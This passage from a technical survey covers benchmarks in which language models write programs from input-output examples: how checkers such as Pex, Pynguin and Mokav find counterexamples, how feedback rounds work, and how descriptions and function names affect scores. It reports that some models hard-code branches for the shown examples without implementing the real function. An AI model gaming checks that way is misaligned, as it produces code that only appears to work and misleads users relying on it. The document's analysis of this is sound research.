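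The distribution of inputs matters as much as the number of tests. Chan and Cotterell produced their test inputs by giving a small Llama model a task's ten initial examples and having it write more inputs. If that model rarely writes an empty list, a program can fail on every empty list and still meet the bound. They acknowledge that a tool that searches for counterexamples may find one that their distribution rarely produces.

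### Pex and the wrapper

Pex looks for such rare inputs by reading the code. Fu and colleagues use it on a wrapper, a small function that runs both programs on the same input and raises an error if their outputs differ. In simplified form:

```
void Compare(int x) {
    if (Reference.Puzzle(x) != Model.Puzzle(x))
        throw new Exception("Mismatch");
}
```

Suppose the target function adds 17, and the model's program does the same except for a stray line that returns 0 when `x` is 1,234,567. Random testing over all 32-bit integers has one chance in 4.3 billion per test of hitting that value. Pex gets there in two runs:

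1. It runs the wrapper on a simple input such as 0. Both programs return 17. Meanwhile Pex records the conditions that determined the route through the code, among them that `x` is not 1,234,567.
2. It reverses that condition and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns 1,234,567. On this input the reference code returns 1,234,584 and the model's program returns 0, so the wrapper raises its error and Pex has a counterexample.

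The technique is called dynamic symbolic execution. The wrapper suits Pex well because Pex was made to find inputs that reach as many lines of a program as possible, and one line of the wrapper runs only when there is a disagreement. Tillmann and de Halleux (2008) report in *Pex* that the tool found errors in a core component of Microsoft's .NET platform, which about 40 testers had already worked on over five years.

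Pex has known weaknesses. A loop can create an unlimited number of paths through a program, and a loop that makes one yes/no decision for each of 100 array elements creates up to $2^{100}$. Tillmann and de Halleux reduce the problem by spreading the search across different parts of the program, so that Pex doesn't spend all its time unrolling one loop. For strings and floating-point numbers, Pex has no exact solving procedure and relies on heuristic search, as Tillmann explains. Pex also needs a time limit. In Code Hunt, it had 30 seconds in total and two seconds for each problem it sent to the solver, and a player won if Pex found no counterexample in that time.

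All six models that Fu and colleagues tested did best on functions that manipulate strings. String tasks may be easier to infer from examples, but because Pex is weak on strings, some of the advantage could also come from wrong programs it failed to catch.

### Pynguin and Mokav

CodeARC has no stock of hidden examples. Its verdicts come from two tools for Python, which work in very different ways.

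*Pynguin* (Lukasczyk and Fraser, 2022) presents a general tool of the same name for writing tests. The tool generates test inputs without solving equations, keeps those that make new parts of the code run, varies them and repeats. It also records what the code returned, so a developer can rerun the tests on a later version and see whether anything has changed. In an experiment on 118 Python modules, its best search method covered 68% of the branches on average after ten minutes, compared with 63.6% for purely random generation.

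Covering all the code is a weaker goal than finding an input on which two programs disagree. Suppose one program doubles a number and another squares it. The test `x = 2` runs every line of both, and both return 4. A tool designed only for coverage could stop there, but Pex still has a line to reach because of its wrapper.

Pynguin can also generate inputs that make no sense for the function being tested. Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, and when they don't, Pynguin picks types at random. Lukasczyk and Fraser give the example of a function that takes three side lengths and names the kind of triangle. Pynguin might pass the list `["foo", "bar"]` as all three arguments, and the function would return "Equilateral triangle" because they are equal. *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (2025) adds that Pynguin ignores limits on inputs even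 when they are stated in a function's documentation. A checker that uses Pynguin can therefore reject answers based on inputs that no one would ever use.

*Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for an input on which two programs give different outputs. The prompt contains both programs, the model's own description of each, and an input on which their outputs agree. It also lists any variable that took a value in one program that it never took in the other, as a clue to where the programs diverge. The model proposes new inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the outputs still agree, Mokav gives the model the results and prompts it for more inputs. By default, it runs up to ten rounds, with ten proposed inputs in each.

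In one case, two versions of a program took four stick lengths, sorted them, and printed whether any three neighbouring lengths could form a triangle, only a flat segment, or neither. Both printed "TRIANGLE" for 4, 2, 1 and 3. One version misspelled "SEGMENT" as "SIGMENT", so their outputs differed only when the sticks could form a segment but not a triangle. Mokav exposed the difference with the input 5, 2, 1 and 3.

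Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav and Pynguin on 1,535 pairs of programs from the competition site Codeforces, all known to differ. Mokav found a counterexample for 81.7% of the pairs and Pynguin for 4.9%. Pynguin would probably do better on CodeARC, where functions take ordinary arguments. Codeforces programs read lines of text in a fixed format, which a tool that guesses inputs will rarely produce. But even Mokav missed 280 pairs of programs that differed.

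The result also depends on the language model inside Mokav, since a better model will find more counterexamples and so lower all scores. Chan and Cotterell therefore used Qwen2.5-32B to check all the programs in their experiments. CodeARC scores from papers that used different models for checking are not strictly comparable.

### Why no checker can be perfect

Better tools will miss fewer differences, but no tool can catch all of them. Suppose a perfect checker could always correctly determine whether two programs agree on every input. Take any program $Q$ that needs no input, and write a function that accepts a number $n$, runs $Q$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $Q$ has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Compare this with a function that always returns 0. The two agree on every $n$ exactly when $Q$ never finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program ever finishes,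 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Banning infinite loops doesn't help, because both functions in this argument always return an answer. Using the wrapper doesn't help either because, as Tillmann and de Halleux note, no algorithm can always determine whether any input reaches a given line of a program.

The argument depends on an unlimited supply of inputs. For three integers from 0 to 20, a checker can try all 9,261 triples, so its verdict is certain. This quickly becomes impractical. A function of two unrestricted 32-bit integers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion tests per second.

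A checker's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. Anyone can run the counterexample behind a rejection and see the disagreement, but a program may be accepted only because the search was too short. Benchmark scores are therefore too high to the extent that checkers miss real differences. They can also be too low if checkers reject programs for differences that don't matter.

### Programs that fit the examples and fail the checker

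Wei and colleagues measured how often programs fit the examples but fail the checker. They took the first program that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, wrote for each CodeARC function, in both the version with the original names and the version with neutral ones, for a total of 2,228 programs. Of these, 1,506 (67.6%) fitted all ten initial examples, but only 866 (38.9%) passed the checker. The other 640 programs that fitted the examples, more than four in ten, were wrong on some other input.

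Under PBEBench's rule, where fitting the examples is enough, the success rate of o3-mini's first programs would have been almost 29 percentage points higher.

Wei and colleagues conclude that ten examples often don't specify the function. No finite list can when the inputs are unlimited, so what matters is whether a better guesser would have found the right function from the same ten. In the three-integer task, if all ten examples were false, "always false" would be a reasonable answer. But if (4, 9, 13), (6, 2, 8) and (7, 7, 14) were true, and the other seven were false and had a third number smaller than the sum of the first two, a model could answer "the first two sum to at most the third". That rule would fit all ten examples but would be a poor choice, because most people would see that the first two numbers sum to exactly the third in every true example.

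The 640 programs could be any mixture of these two cases. In a later experiment in the same paper, allowing o3-mini up to 30 examples instead of 10 raised its final success rate only from 51.3% to 56.1%, which suggests that the number of examples isn't the whole problem. However, the model chose the additional inputs itself and may have chosen uninformative ones.

Chan and Cotterell have more direct evidence of poor choices, though from smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their system started with one example and requested more until the language model's probabilities made one behaviour more likely than all the others combined. Runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average. Depending on the model, between 34% and 63% of all runs ended with a program that fitted every example and was wrong. In those runs, the poor choice also caused the shortage of examples.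 More were available, but the model's prior gave the wrong program so much probability that the system stopped requesting them.

In another 13% to 49% of runs, none of the sampled programs fitted the examples. Ambiguity can't explain those failures, because the models couldn't write a program that matched even the examples they were shown.

Calling a choice poor also requires a standard of comparison, and Chan and Cotterell point out that CodeARC's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible given the examples.

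The 38.9% isn't exact either. If CodeARC's checker missed wrong programs as often as Mokav did on the Codeforces pairs, the 640 it caught would be 81.7% of the wrong programs, and about 32.5% of all programs would be correct. This is only a rough illustration, because the two sets of programs are very different and CodeARC also uses Pynguin.

### When the reference code crashes

Some of the rejected programs may have been correct. Wei and colleagues describe one case, a function that checks whether all elements of a list are distinct. After seeing the ten initial examples, the model requested outputs for ten more inputs, including lists containing negative numbers, empty strings, and a mixture of 1 and 1.0. It correctly concluded that the function looks for duplicates, and wrote a program that compares every element with every later one.

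The checker rejected the model's program on the input `[1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]`, which contains two identical lists. The program returns `False` because of the duplicate, but the reference code stops with a `TypeError`. The reference code puts the elements into a Python set, which drops duplicates, and checks whether the number of elements has changed. Python sets can't contain lists, because lists are "unhashable" (Python can't give them the fixed code that a set uses to store its elements). The checker reported only that the reference code had produced an error and the model's hadn't. The model inferred the reason, switched to a set, and passed.

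If the task had been described in words as checking whether all elements are distinct, the rejected program would have been correct, and arguably better than the reference code. None of the 20 examples the model had seen contained a list inside a list. The crash is a side effect of how someone wrote an exercise solution, and the benchmark made it part of the target function.

The same few lines contain at least one more accident of this kind. Python's "not a number" value, NaN, doesn't count as equal to itself. If a list contains the same NaN object twice, the pairwise program reports that the elements are distinct, while the reference code reports that they aren't, because its set keeps only one copy. Nobody who wanted a duplicate check would have had an opinion about this case beforehand. It is not known how many of the 640 rejected programs failed on inputs like these.

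Whether a program should copy a crash depends on what the program is for. Someone replacing a component of a running system may well want the `TypeError`, because other code may rely on catching it. In Code Hunt, if the hidden function raises an error, the player's function has to raise the same type of error. Chan and Cotterell are slightly more lenient and treat every crash or timeout as the same special output, so two programs agree if both fail, whatever the reason. A spreadsheet user looking for duplicates, however, would rather get an answer than an error message.

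A benchmark can avoid much of the problem by stating which inputs it permits. In InterCode, a signature that specifies an array of integers rules out nested lists, and the checker would never use one as a test input.

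## Giving the model new examples in rounds

Researchers can use a counterexample for feedback as well as for scoring. They can pair it with the correct output and give it to the model as another input-output example, then let the model revise its code. Microsoft built a game on this idea about ten years before anyone tested language models with it.

### The game with the secret function

In Code Hunt, which opened in March 2014, the player sees a nearly empty function called `Puzzle` and has to make it behave like a secret one. Some levels include a short description in English, and others have none. As Tillmann, Bishop and colleagues explain in *Code Hunt*, the player writes some C# or Java and presses a button labelled "Capture Code". A server then uses Pex to compare the two functions and returns a table in which each row shows an input and the output of each function. The player studies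 the rows where the outputs differ, changes the code and presses the button again. If Pex finds no difference, the player wins the level.

The table contains only some of the tests that Pex generated, because a player who saw all of them could win by hard-coding the listed outputs.

People often needed many tries to solve a puzzle. *Code Hunt*, a 2015 paper by Bishop, Horspool and colleagues on the game's contests, reports that the 2,353 players in one large contest averaged 41 tries per level, while the top 350 averaged 7.6. In another contest, one player solved a puzzle on the 108th attempt. *Preliminary Analysis of Code Hunt Data Set from a Contest*, by McCauley, Nsiah-Ababio and colleagues, covers a 48-hour contest in which 259 students submitted about 13,000 programs for 24 puzzles, or roughly 50 per student. Many of these tries weren't serious answers, because players also submitted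 programs just to get more rows in the table. Players with slow internet connections submitted less often.

The designers also couldn't tell in advance which functions people would find hard to guess. They rated two puzzles 2 out of 5 for difficulty, but players needed an average of 3.9 tries for one and 45 for the other. In the practice levels, unusually many players gave up around puzzles that involved division or uncommon operators. Bishop and colleagues suspect that players didn't think of division. If so, the players' program prior was a poor match for the designers' habits.

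According to Microsoft's *Code Hunt* page, over 350,000 people had played the game by August 2016. Tillmann and colleagues mention an early system that automated some of the players' work using genetic programming, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps the better ones. It solved one puzzle from the game's predecessor in about 77 steps.

### The same game with stricter rules

Fu and colleagues put a language model in the player's place. One attempt at a task goes like this:

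1. The model receives the first prompt, which contains an instruction, $N$ initial examples and the function's signature. It writes a C# function.
2. The system runs the function on those $N$ examples. A wrong output, a crash or a timeout ends the attempt as a failure.
3. The checker looks for inputs on which the function and the reference code disagree, first among the hidden examples and then with Pex. If it finds none, the attempt has succeeded.
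4. If it finds some, the reference code supplies the right outputs. The model receives these new examples in a feedback prompt, together with the signature and the whole conversation so far. It gets up to $N$ of them if they come from the hidden examples, and all of them if they come from Pex.
5. The model writes one revised function. The system runs it on every example shown so far, old and new. A single wrong output ends the attempt as a failure. Otherwise the process returns to step 3.
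6. An attempt that hasn't succeeded within five rounds has failed. The answer to the first prompt counts as the first round.

Step 5 is much harsher than Code Hunt. A Code Hunt player who fixes one row of the table and breaks another can press the button again, and most players evidently did so dozens of times, but a model that makes the same mistake is eliminated.

The model also gets less feedback than a Code Hunt player, whose table includes what their own code returned. The feedback prompt only describes the earlier examples as incomplete and lists some more. It doesn't state that the model's function got the new examples wrong or show what the function returned, so the model has to work out both by tracing its own code.

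The three-integer task, which checks whether the third number equals the sum of the first two, makes a good test run with $N = 3$. The model sees (1, 2, 3) = true, (10, 5, 2) = false and (5, 2, 3) = false, and suppose it decides that the numbers have to be strictly increasing:

```
return x < y && y < z;
```

This fits all three examples, so the attempt survives step 2. The checker then finds disagreements, and the feedback prompt contains:

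```
Puzzle(2, 3, 4) = false
Puzzle(1, 2, 5) = false
Puzzle(1, 1, 2) = true
```

The model's function gives the opposite answer on every line. The new examples also exclude some rules that the model didn't propose. For instance, (2, 3, 4) = false excludes "the three numbers are consecutive".

If the model revises its function to `x + y == z`, the checker finds no errors and the attempt succeeds. If it writes "the first number is 1 and the third is less than 4", another wrong rule that fits all six examples, it gets another round, perhaps with (4, 9, 13) = true. If it keeps the old rule and adds exceptions for (2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 5) but not (1, 1, 2), the attempt is over, even though the function now handles two of the three new examples.

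### Fitting the examples and matching the function

Fu and colleagues report two scores. One, which I'll call the fitting score only in the sense of step 2, shows whether the function from the first prompt gives the right output on every example in that prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. $N$ was 3, 5, 7 or 10. Each of the 172 tasks has five sets of initial examples, which makes 860 combinations of task and set, which they call executions. In each execution, the model wrote ten functions from the first prompt, and each function that fitted the examples continued as a separate attempt. Each model wrote 34,400 of these first functions across the four values of $N$.

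With exactly ten samples, pass@10 is simply the share of executions in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded:

| Model | Fitting, 3 examples | Fitting, 10 examples | Matching, 3 examples | Matching, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
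| Gemma 7B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Even the best model, with ten tries, failed to reproduce three examples almost half the time. GPT-4o-mini's single-try fitting score was 0.31 with three examples and 0.27 with ten, and its single-try matching score was 0.16 in both cases. All six models did better with a description in words.

The prompt may have lowered the models' scores, but probably not by much. Fu and colleagues tested the five open models on the 24 Code Hunt tasks with three other kinds of prompt, which encouraged step-by-step reasoning, assigned the model a role, or included worked examples. Assigning a role slightly improved the fitting score, but none of the three beat the plain prompt on the matching score.

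More examples made the fitting score worse because each example is also a test, and ten tests are harder to pass than three. In the three-integer task, the program that always returns false fits three random examples 93% of the time and ten random examples 78% of the time. More examples also give the model more information, which should raise the score, but for these models the stricter test had the larger effect.

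The matching score has no such penalty. A function that agrees with the reference code everywhere passes any number of examples, so raising $N$ removes only wrong functions. For GPT-4o-mini, about 52% of the first functions to fit three examples eventually led to a match, compared with about 59% of the first to fit ten.

One reason the extra information didn't raise GPT-4o-mini's matching score by more is that feedback made up for much of the poorer start. The model solved 211 executions from the first prompt alone when it had three initial examples, and 243 when it had ten. After all the rounds, the totals were 257 and 270. The executions that began with three examples had received more examples along the way, and the gap had narrowed from 32 to 13.

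### Why a list of special cases can't win

Llama 2 did more input matching than any other model in the test, and its matching score was the smallest fraction of its fitting score. In the x + 17 task, it wrote one branch per example. CodeLlama, a version of the same model with further training on code, tried to find a formula and came up with this:

```
return (x * x - 10) % 100;
```

For the inputs 17, 35 and −21, this gives 79, 15 and 31, but the correct outputs are 34, 52 and −4. CodeLlama's function was at least based on a rule, but it got every example wrong and the attempt ended immediately. Llama 2's function went on to the next step.

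The less promising answer therefore gets the higher fitting score. With three examples, the two models had the same fitting score, 0.33, but CodeLlama's matching score was four times as high. Fu and colleagues noticed the pattern when they examined the 15 cases in which Llama 2 most outperformed CodeLlama. They then searched all the generated code for input matching and found it in every model's code, though considerably less in DeepSeek-Coder's and Gemma's.

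Later rounds expose input matching because almost any new input is a counterexample, so the checker immediately finds a disagreement among the hidden examples. If the model responds by adding a branch for each new example, five rounds of three examples give it 15 branches, and the program still fails on almost any other input. Even if the branches covered all the hidden examples, Pex would analyze the conditions in the code and choose a number that none of them mention. The exception is a function with very few possible inputs. For example, a function of two true-or-false values has only four possible inputs, so a program with one branch for each is correct.

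Code can reproduce every example it was given without implementing the function that produced them. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this the overfitting trap in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*. In their example, a hidden function returns the prime factors of a number, with outputs such as 6 → [2, 3], 8 → [2, 2, 2] and 30 → [2, 3, 5]. A lookup table reproduces all the examples but fails on 9, which is not in the table.

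The same task shows how new examples can push a program towards a general rule. Suppose the program divides by 2 once if it can, and then lists whatever is left. It is right for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, but for 8 it returns [2, 4]. Replacing the `if` with a `while` loop, so that it keeps dividing by 2, fixes both 8 and 12. The program still returns [2, 15] for 30, and the natural repair is to try larger divisors as well. A model could instead add special cases for 8 and 30, and the examples alone would not prevent this. Dong and colleagues instruct the model not to do this, and their system lowers a program's score if its code overlaps too much with the examples.

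### Almost every success came early

The best-known result from Fu and colleagues, and the reason for their paper's title, is that feedback added very little. These are the numbers of executions, out of 860, in which at least one attempt matched the target function:

| Model | 3 examples, first round | 3 examples, all rounds | 10 examples, first round | 10 examples, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
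| GPT-4o-mini | 211 | 257 | 243 | 270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 175 | 189 | 209 | 209 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98 | 101 | 102 | 103 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 92 | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B | 57 | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 30 | 27 | 27 |

With three initial examples, four of the six models had over 95% of their successes in the first round. GPT-4o-mini, the best model, had 82% with three examples and 90% with ten. The share also varied for the weaker models. CodeGemma's, for example, fell to 87% with five or seven examples.

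Fu and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at using feedback. They add that the most common error was failing an example the model had already seen, and that revised functions often just added special cases. They advise users to choose the first examples carefully and to start a new conversation after a few rounds. The second suggestion is plausible, since a new prompt wouldn't contain the model's earlier mistakes, but they don't report an experiment that tests it.

 

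The share of successes that fall in the first round is a poor measure of how well a model uses feedback, because easy tasks tend to be solved first and are then removed. For example, if a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with probability 0.8 in every round and can never solve the other 50, it will on average solve 40 in the first round, 8 in the second and about 2 after that. First-round successes make up 80% of the total because only 10 solvable tasks remain after the first round, even though the model is just as likely to solve each of them in the second.

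The totals also leave out some repairs, because an execution counts as solved as soon as one of its ten attempts succeeds. If three attempts are correct in the first round and feedback fixes two others, the execution counts only as a first-round success.

The stopping rule lowers the models' success rate more. Suppose that each revised function is right 25% of the time, fits all the shown examples but is wrong elsewhere another 25% of the time, and breaks a shown example the remaining 50%. With four chances to revise, an attempt succeeds 33% of the time under these rules, where breaking a shown example ends the attempt. If it only used up a round, as it does in Code Hunt, the success rate would be 68%. These percentages are invented, but breaking a shown example was the most common error in the experiment.

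A fairer measure counts only the executions in which feedback could still make a difference. With three initial examples, GPT-4o-mini produced at least one fitting function in about 473 executions and had already solved 211 of them. It received counterexamples in the remaining 262 or so and went on to solve 46 of these, or 18%. DeepSeek-Coder solved 14 out of about 186, or 8%. The other four models together solved 8 out of almost 900, or less than 1%.

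On this measure, GPT-4o-mini made some use of feedback and the four weakest models made practically none. Those four may have had trouble using additional examples in general, not just ones that arrive later in a conversation, because putting more examples in the first prompt hardly helped them either. Going from three initial examples to ten changed CodeLlama's first-round successes from 98 to 102, CodeGemma's from 92 to 94, Gemma's from 57 to 59 and Llama 2's from 29 to 27.

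DeepSeek-Coder's results fit the authors' reading best. Seven more examples at the start gave it 34 more first-round successes, for a total of 209, whereas feedback after three examples added only 14, for a total of 189. It could evidently learn from more examples, but it learned less when they came in later rounds under the strict stopping rule. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with 257 successes from three examples plus feedback, compared with 243 from ten examples without feedback.

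### What newer models do with feedback

All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and five were small for their time. No one appears to have published results for newer models on this protocol. Dong and colleagues cite the work but built their own benchmark, and Chan and Cotterell took their tasks from CodeARC. The best evidence about current models therefore comes from experiments with different rules.

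Some evidence suggests that the small models were the problem. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models on ordinary programming problems with descriptions, and gave them error messages and details of failed tests as feedback. The researchers kept only the 32 problems that models had failed most often, so there were few easy tasks to leave the pool. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept improving from one round to the next and gained more than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't reason this way.

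*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tests GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, MBPP+ and APPS, again with natural-language descriptions. Its main finding is that whether a model recovers from a wrong first program depends overwhelmingly on the task. This supports the suspicion that gains are low in later rounds partly because the tasks still unsolved by then are the harder ones.

Dong and colleagues come closer to the original setting, because their models are given only examples. Their system reveals the examples in stages, from easy to hard, and starts each stage with the best program from the previous one. When a program gets some examples wrong, the model is shown a few of the failures, with the wrong outputs or error messages, and proposes a small change to the code. At the end, a program has to pass held-out tests as well as all the visible examples.

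| Model | Direct answer | With staged examples and error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 31% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 57% |

(Each figure is the average of four groups of tasks. For Claude's direct answers the paper prints an average of 44%, but the four group scores average 36%.)

These gains are far larger than anything in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, but feedback is only one possible cause. The system also runs several searches in parallel, keeps the best candidates and steers the model towards simple programs. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that also uses a language model to improve programs over many steps, raised DeepSeek V3.2's score to 47%, so a good part of the gain came from repeated search in general. The results do show that recent models can reach a correct program after writing several that fail on the examples, which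 the stricter protocol never allows.

However, other evidence suggests that letting models choose new examples helps little. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) gave models 741 hidden Python functions and had them describe in words what each one did. In one condition the models saw two fixed examples, and in the other they could also run the function on inputs of their own choice. Being able to run the function made no statistically significant difference for most models. Five of the stronger ones, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Ashok and colleagues found that models often stopped testing too early because they were overconfident in their current guess.

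That failure can't occur in Fu and colleagues' protocol, where the checker decides when to stop and every new example contradicts the model's latest function. A model that picks its own inputs may pick only ones that confirm its guess, and so learn little from the answers. It could therefore do badly because it chose poor inputs, even if it would correct its code when shown a counterexample.

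## Comparing examples with natural-language descriptions

When a model fails to reproduce a function from examples, it may be unable to write that function. If it succeeds when given a description in words, it can evidently write the code, and its difficulty was inferring the rule from the examples. Either the examples were consistent with too many rules, or they were enough to identify the right one and the model missed it.

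A fair comparison varies only the natural-language description. Both prompts need the same functions, signatures, neutral names and examples, and the model needs the same number of attempts, feedback and checker with each. Most docstrings copied from HumanEval break this rule because they contain worked examples as well as a description.

The best-known comparison, by Fu and colleagues, used different examples in the two kinds of prompt. GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 was 0.90 with the tasks' original prompts and about 0.31 with examples supplied in rounds. With a single attempt, the scores were 0.84 and 0.16. But the original prompts included examples that people had picked by hand, while the examples-only prompts contained random ones. Random sets for the three-integer task usually contain no "true" output, which a person explaining the function to a colleague would include.

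### Adding words to the same examples

Fu and colleagues also ran a better-controlled version. They kept the random examples and the rounds, and added either a few keywords or a full description to the prompt. These are the pass@5 scores for matching the target function:

| Model | Examples only | With keywords | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
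| CodeGemma 7B | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The gap hardly shrinks when random examples replace the hand-picked ones, so the hand-picked examples explain little of it. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 with the original prompts and 0.88 with a full description and random examples. Gemma's score fell more, from 0.45 to 0.32. Good examples may still matter much more when there is no description.

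Adding examples to a good description helps a model far less than adding a description to examples. In *DatalogBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 136 English questions. The models had to answer by writing programs in Datalog, a language for logical queries over tables of facts. Li and colleagues included one worked example in only some of the prompts, and scored every program on inputs the model hadn't seen. The example raised the share of correct programs by about six percentage points. They had revised the questions so that each one, together with the table layout, allowed only one intended output, which left little ambiguity for an example to resolve. Every prompt contained the question, though, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would do with examples alone.

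### What a keyword gives away

For the function that adds 17 to an integer, the full description was "return x+17" and the keyword was "Arithmetic Operation". The keyword doesn't specify the number 17 or even addition, but it shifts the program prior toward arithmetic programs. Other kinds of program, such as a list of `if` statements or a rule about the digits, become much less likely, so the examples have fewer plausible alternatives to rule out.

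A small shift in a model's guesses can have a large effect on pass@5. Suppose that without the keyword, a quarter of the guesses are arithmetic and a fifth of those are right. Then 5% of all guesses are right, and the chance that at least one of five is right is 23%. If the keyword makes every guess arithmetic and changes nothing else, 20% are right, and the chance rises to 67%.

For all six models, keywords closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between examples alone and a full description. Keywords can't help when a model already writes the right kind of program. For example, CodeLlama's attempt at the same function, `(x * x - 10) % 100`, was already arithmetic.

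Fu and colleagues advise users to add keywords even if they are inaccurate. Their experiment supports adding vague keywords but not wrong ones, because people who knew each function chose keywords that were relevant to it. A spreadsheet user who misdescribes the task might make the model less likely to find the answer.

### Which functions the models could infer

Given only examples, GPT-4o-mini failed to write more than 40% of the functions it could write from a description, even though the comparison favoured the examples. A function counted as solved from a description if one of ten programs was right, but the model got ten attempts with each of five different sets of examples.

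DeepSeek-Coder wrote almost as many functions from descriptions as GPT-4o-mini, but inferred considerably fewer from examples. A model can evidently be good at writing code without being as good at finding the rule behind the examples.

For a few functions, however, models did better with examples than with descriptions. In problem 41 of HumanEval, *n* cars drive left to right along an endless road while another *n* drive right to left. The cars all move at the same speed and continue after colliding as if nothing had happened, and the function has to count the collisions. Every car meets every car coming the other way, so the answer is *n* squared. The story about the cars can confuse a model, but examples such as 3 → 9 and 10 → 100 make the rule clear. Fu and colleagues found that most of the functions in this group had confusing descriptions and simple outputs.

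All six models had their highest success rates on string manipulation, followed by mathematics and arrays. Besides Pex's weakness on strings, another reason may be that a string output contains many clues about the function. If a function turns "Ada Lovelace" into "A. L.", a single example shows which characters it kept and what it added, whereas a yes/no output contains at most one bit of information.

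The results were less uniform when Fu and colleagues grouped the functions by input and output type instead. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma did best on strings, while the other three models did best on functions with true-or-false values. Such functions have fewer possible outputs, so simple guesses may succeed more often.

### When the only words are in the function's name

CodeARC tests a much smaller hint. Wei and colleagues scored each model with the original names, such as `is_palindrome`, and with the neutral name `solution`. The models could also request outputs for inputs of their own and submit up to two programs to the checker. Here are five of the 18 models:

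| Model | Original name | Neutral name | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38.6% | 26.7% | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3% | 13.7% | 5.6 |

Every model did worse without the names, by about 8 points on average. Models with similar drops in points can still depend on names to different degrees. Without the names, o3-mini lost about a ninth of its successes and Llama-3.1-8B lost more than a quarter.

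Wei and colleagues note that the models' ranking stayed largely the same and conclude that inductive reasoning is the main factor behind a high score. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because general coding skill or better memory of published solutions would also put the same models on top in both versions.

A function's name can briefly describe the task, which would help even a programmer who had never seen a published solution. It can also trigger recall of code from the training data. The drop in CodeARC's scores when names are removed doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

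Direct evidence that names can trigger recall comes from a different task. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had models predict the outputs of programs, then changed the inputs so that the outputs published with the benchmark were no longer correct. On programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the published output in nine cases. This fell to five when Le and colleagues replaced the names in the code with nearly indistinguishable strings, and to three when they used misleading names. The counts are small, but it is hard to explain why the model would give the old output for a new input unless it had memorized it.

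But a lower score after renaming doesn't prove that a model was relying on recall. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of systems to specify in TLA+, a formal language for designs in which many processes run at once. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2% when they replaced the original names with random strings. Most of the drop came from the grading, because the checker often looked for exact names that the description had never mentioned. When they compared the specifications' behavior and ignored names, the drop was 3.1 points, which could be chance.

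Bisharat and colleagues then separated memory from the difficulty of working with strange names. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the test tasks, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other:

- On tasks that were new to the copy, renaming lowered the score by 4.9 points. The extra training can't explain this drop, because the copy hadn't trained on those tasks.
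- On familiar tasks, renaming cost another 3.3 points. This extra loss is the part that would point to memory, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 7.3, so it may have been chance.

CodeARC's checker compares behaviour, so function names shouldn't affect the grading. But replacing `is_palindrome` with `solution` removes information about what the function does, whereas the renamed TLA+ descriptions kept most of their ordinary words. The renaming could therefore lower CodeARC's scores by several points even if the models had memorised nothing.

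Giving the function a misleading name would be a useful further test. If the examples show a list being reversed but the function is named `sort_list`, a model that writes a sorting function is following the name instead of the examples. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that misleading names can steer what models write about code. It also reports that names had less effect when the answer was clear from the code itself, which suggests that a name should matter less once the examples are informative enough.

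Function names also made fine-tuning look more effective. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on recorded attempts at other functions, written by GPT-4o with access to the hidden code. The model's score rose by 6.0 points with the original names but only 1.3 points with neutral ones, so little of the improvement carried over to working from examples alone.

### Why removing the words leaves memory in place

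Input-output examples, like descriptions, can trigger recall. HumanEval's `incr_list` appears online with its code and worked examples, so a model could recognise the function from one of those examples alone.

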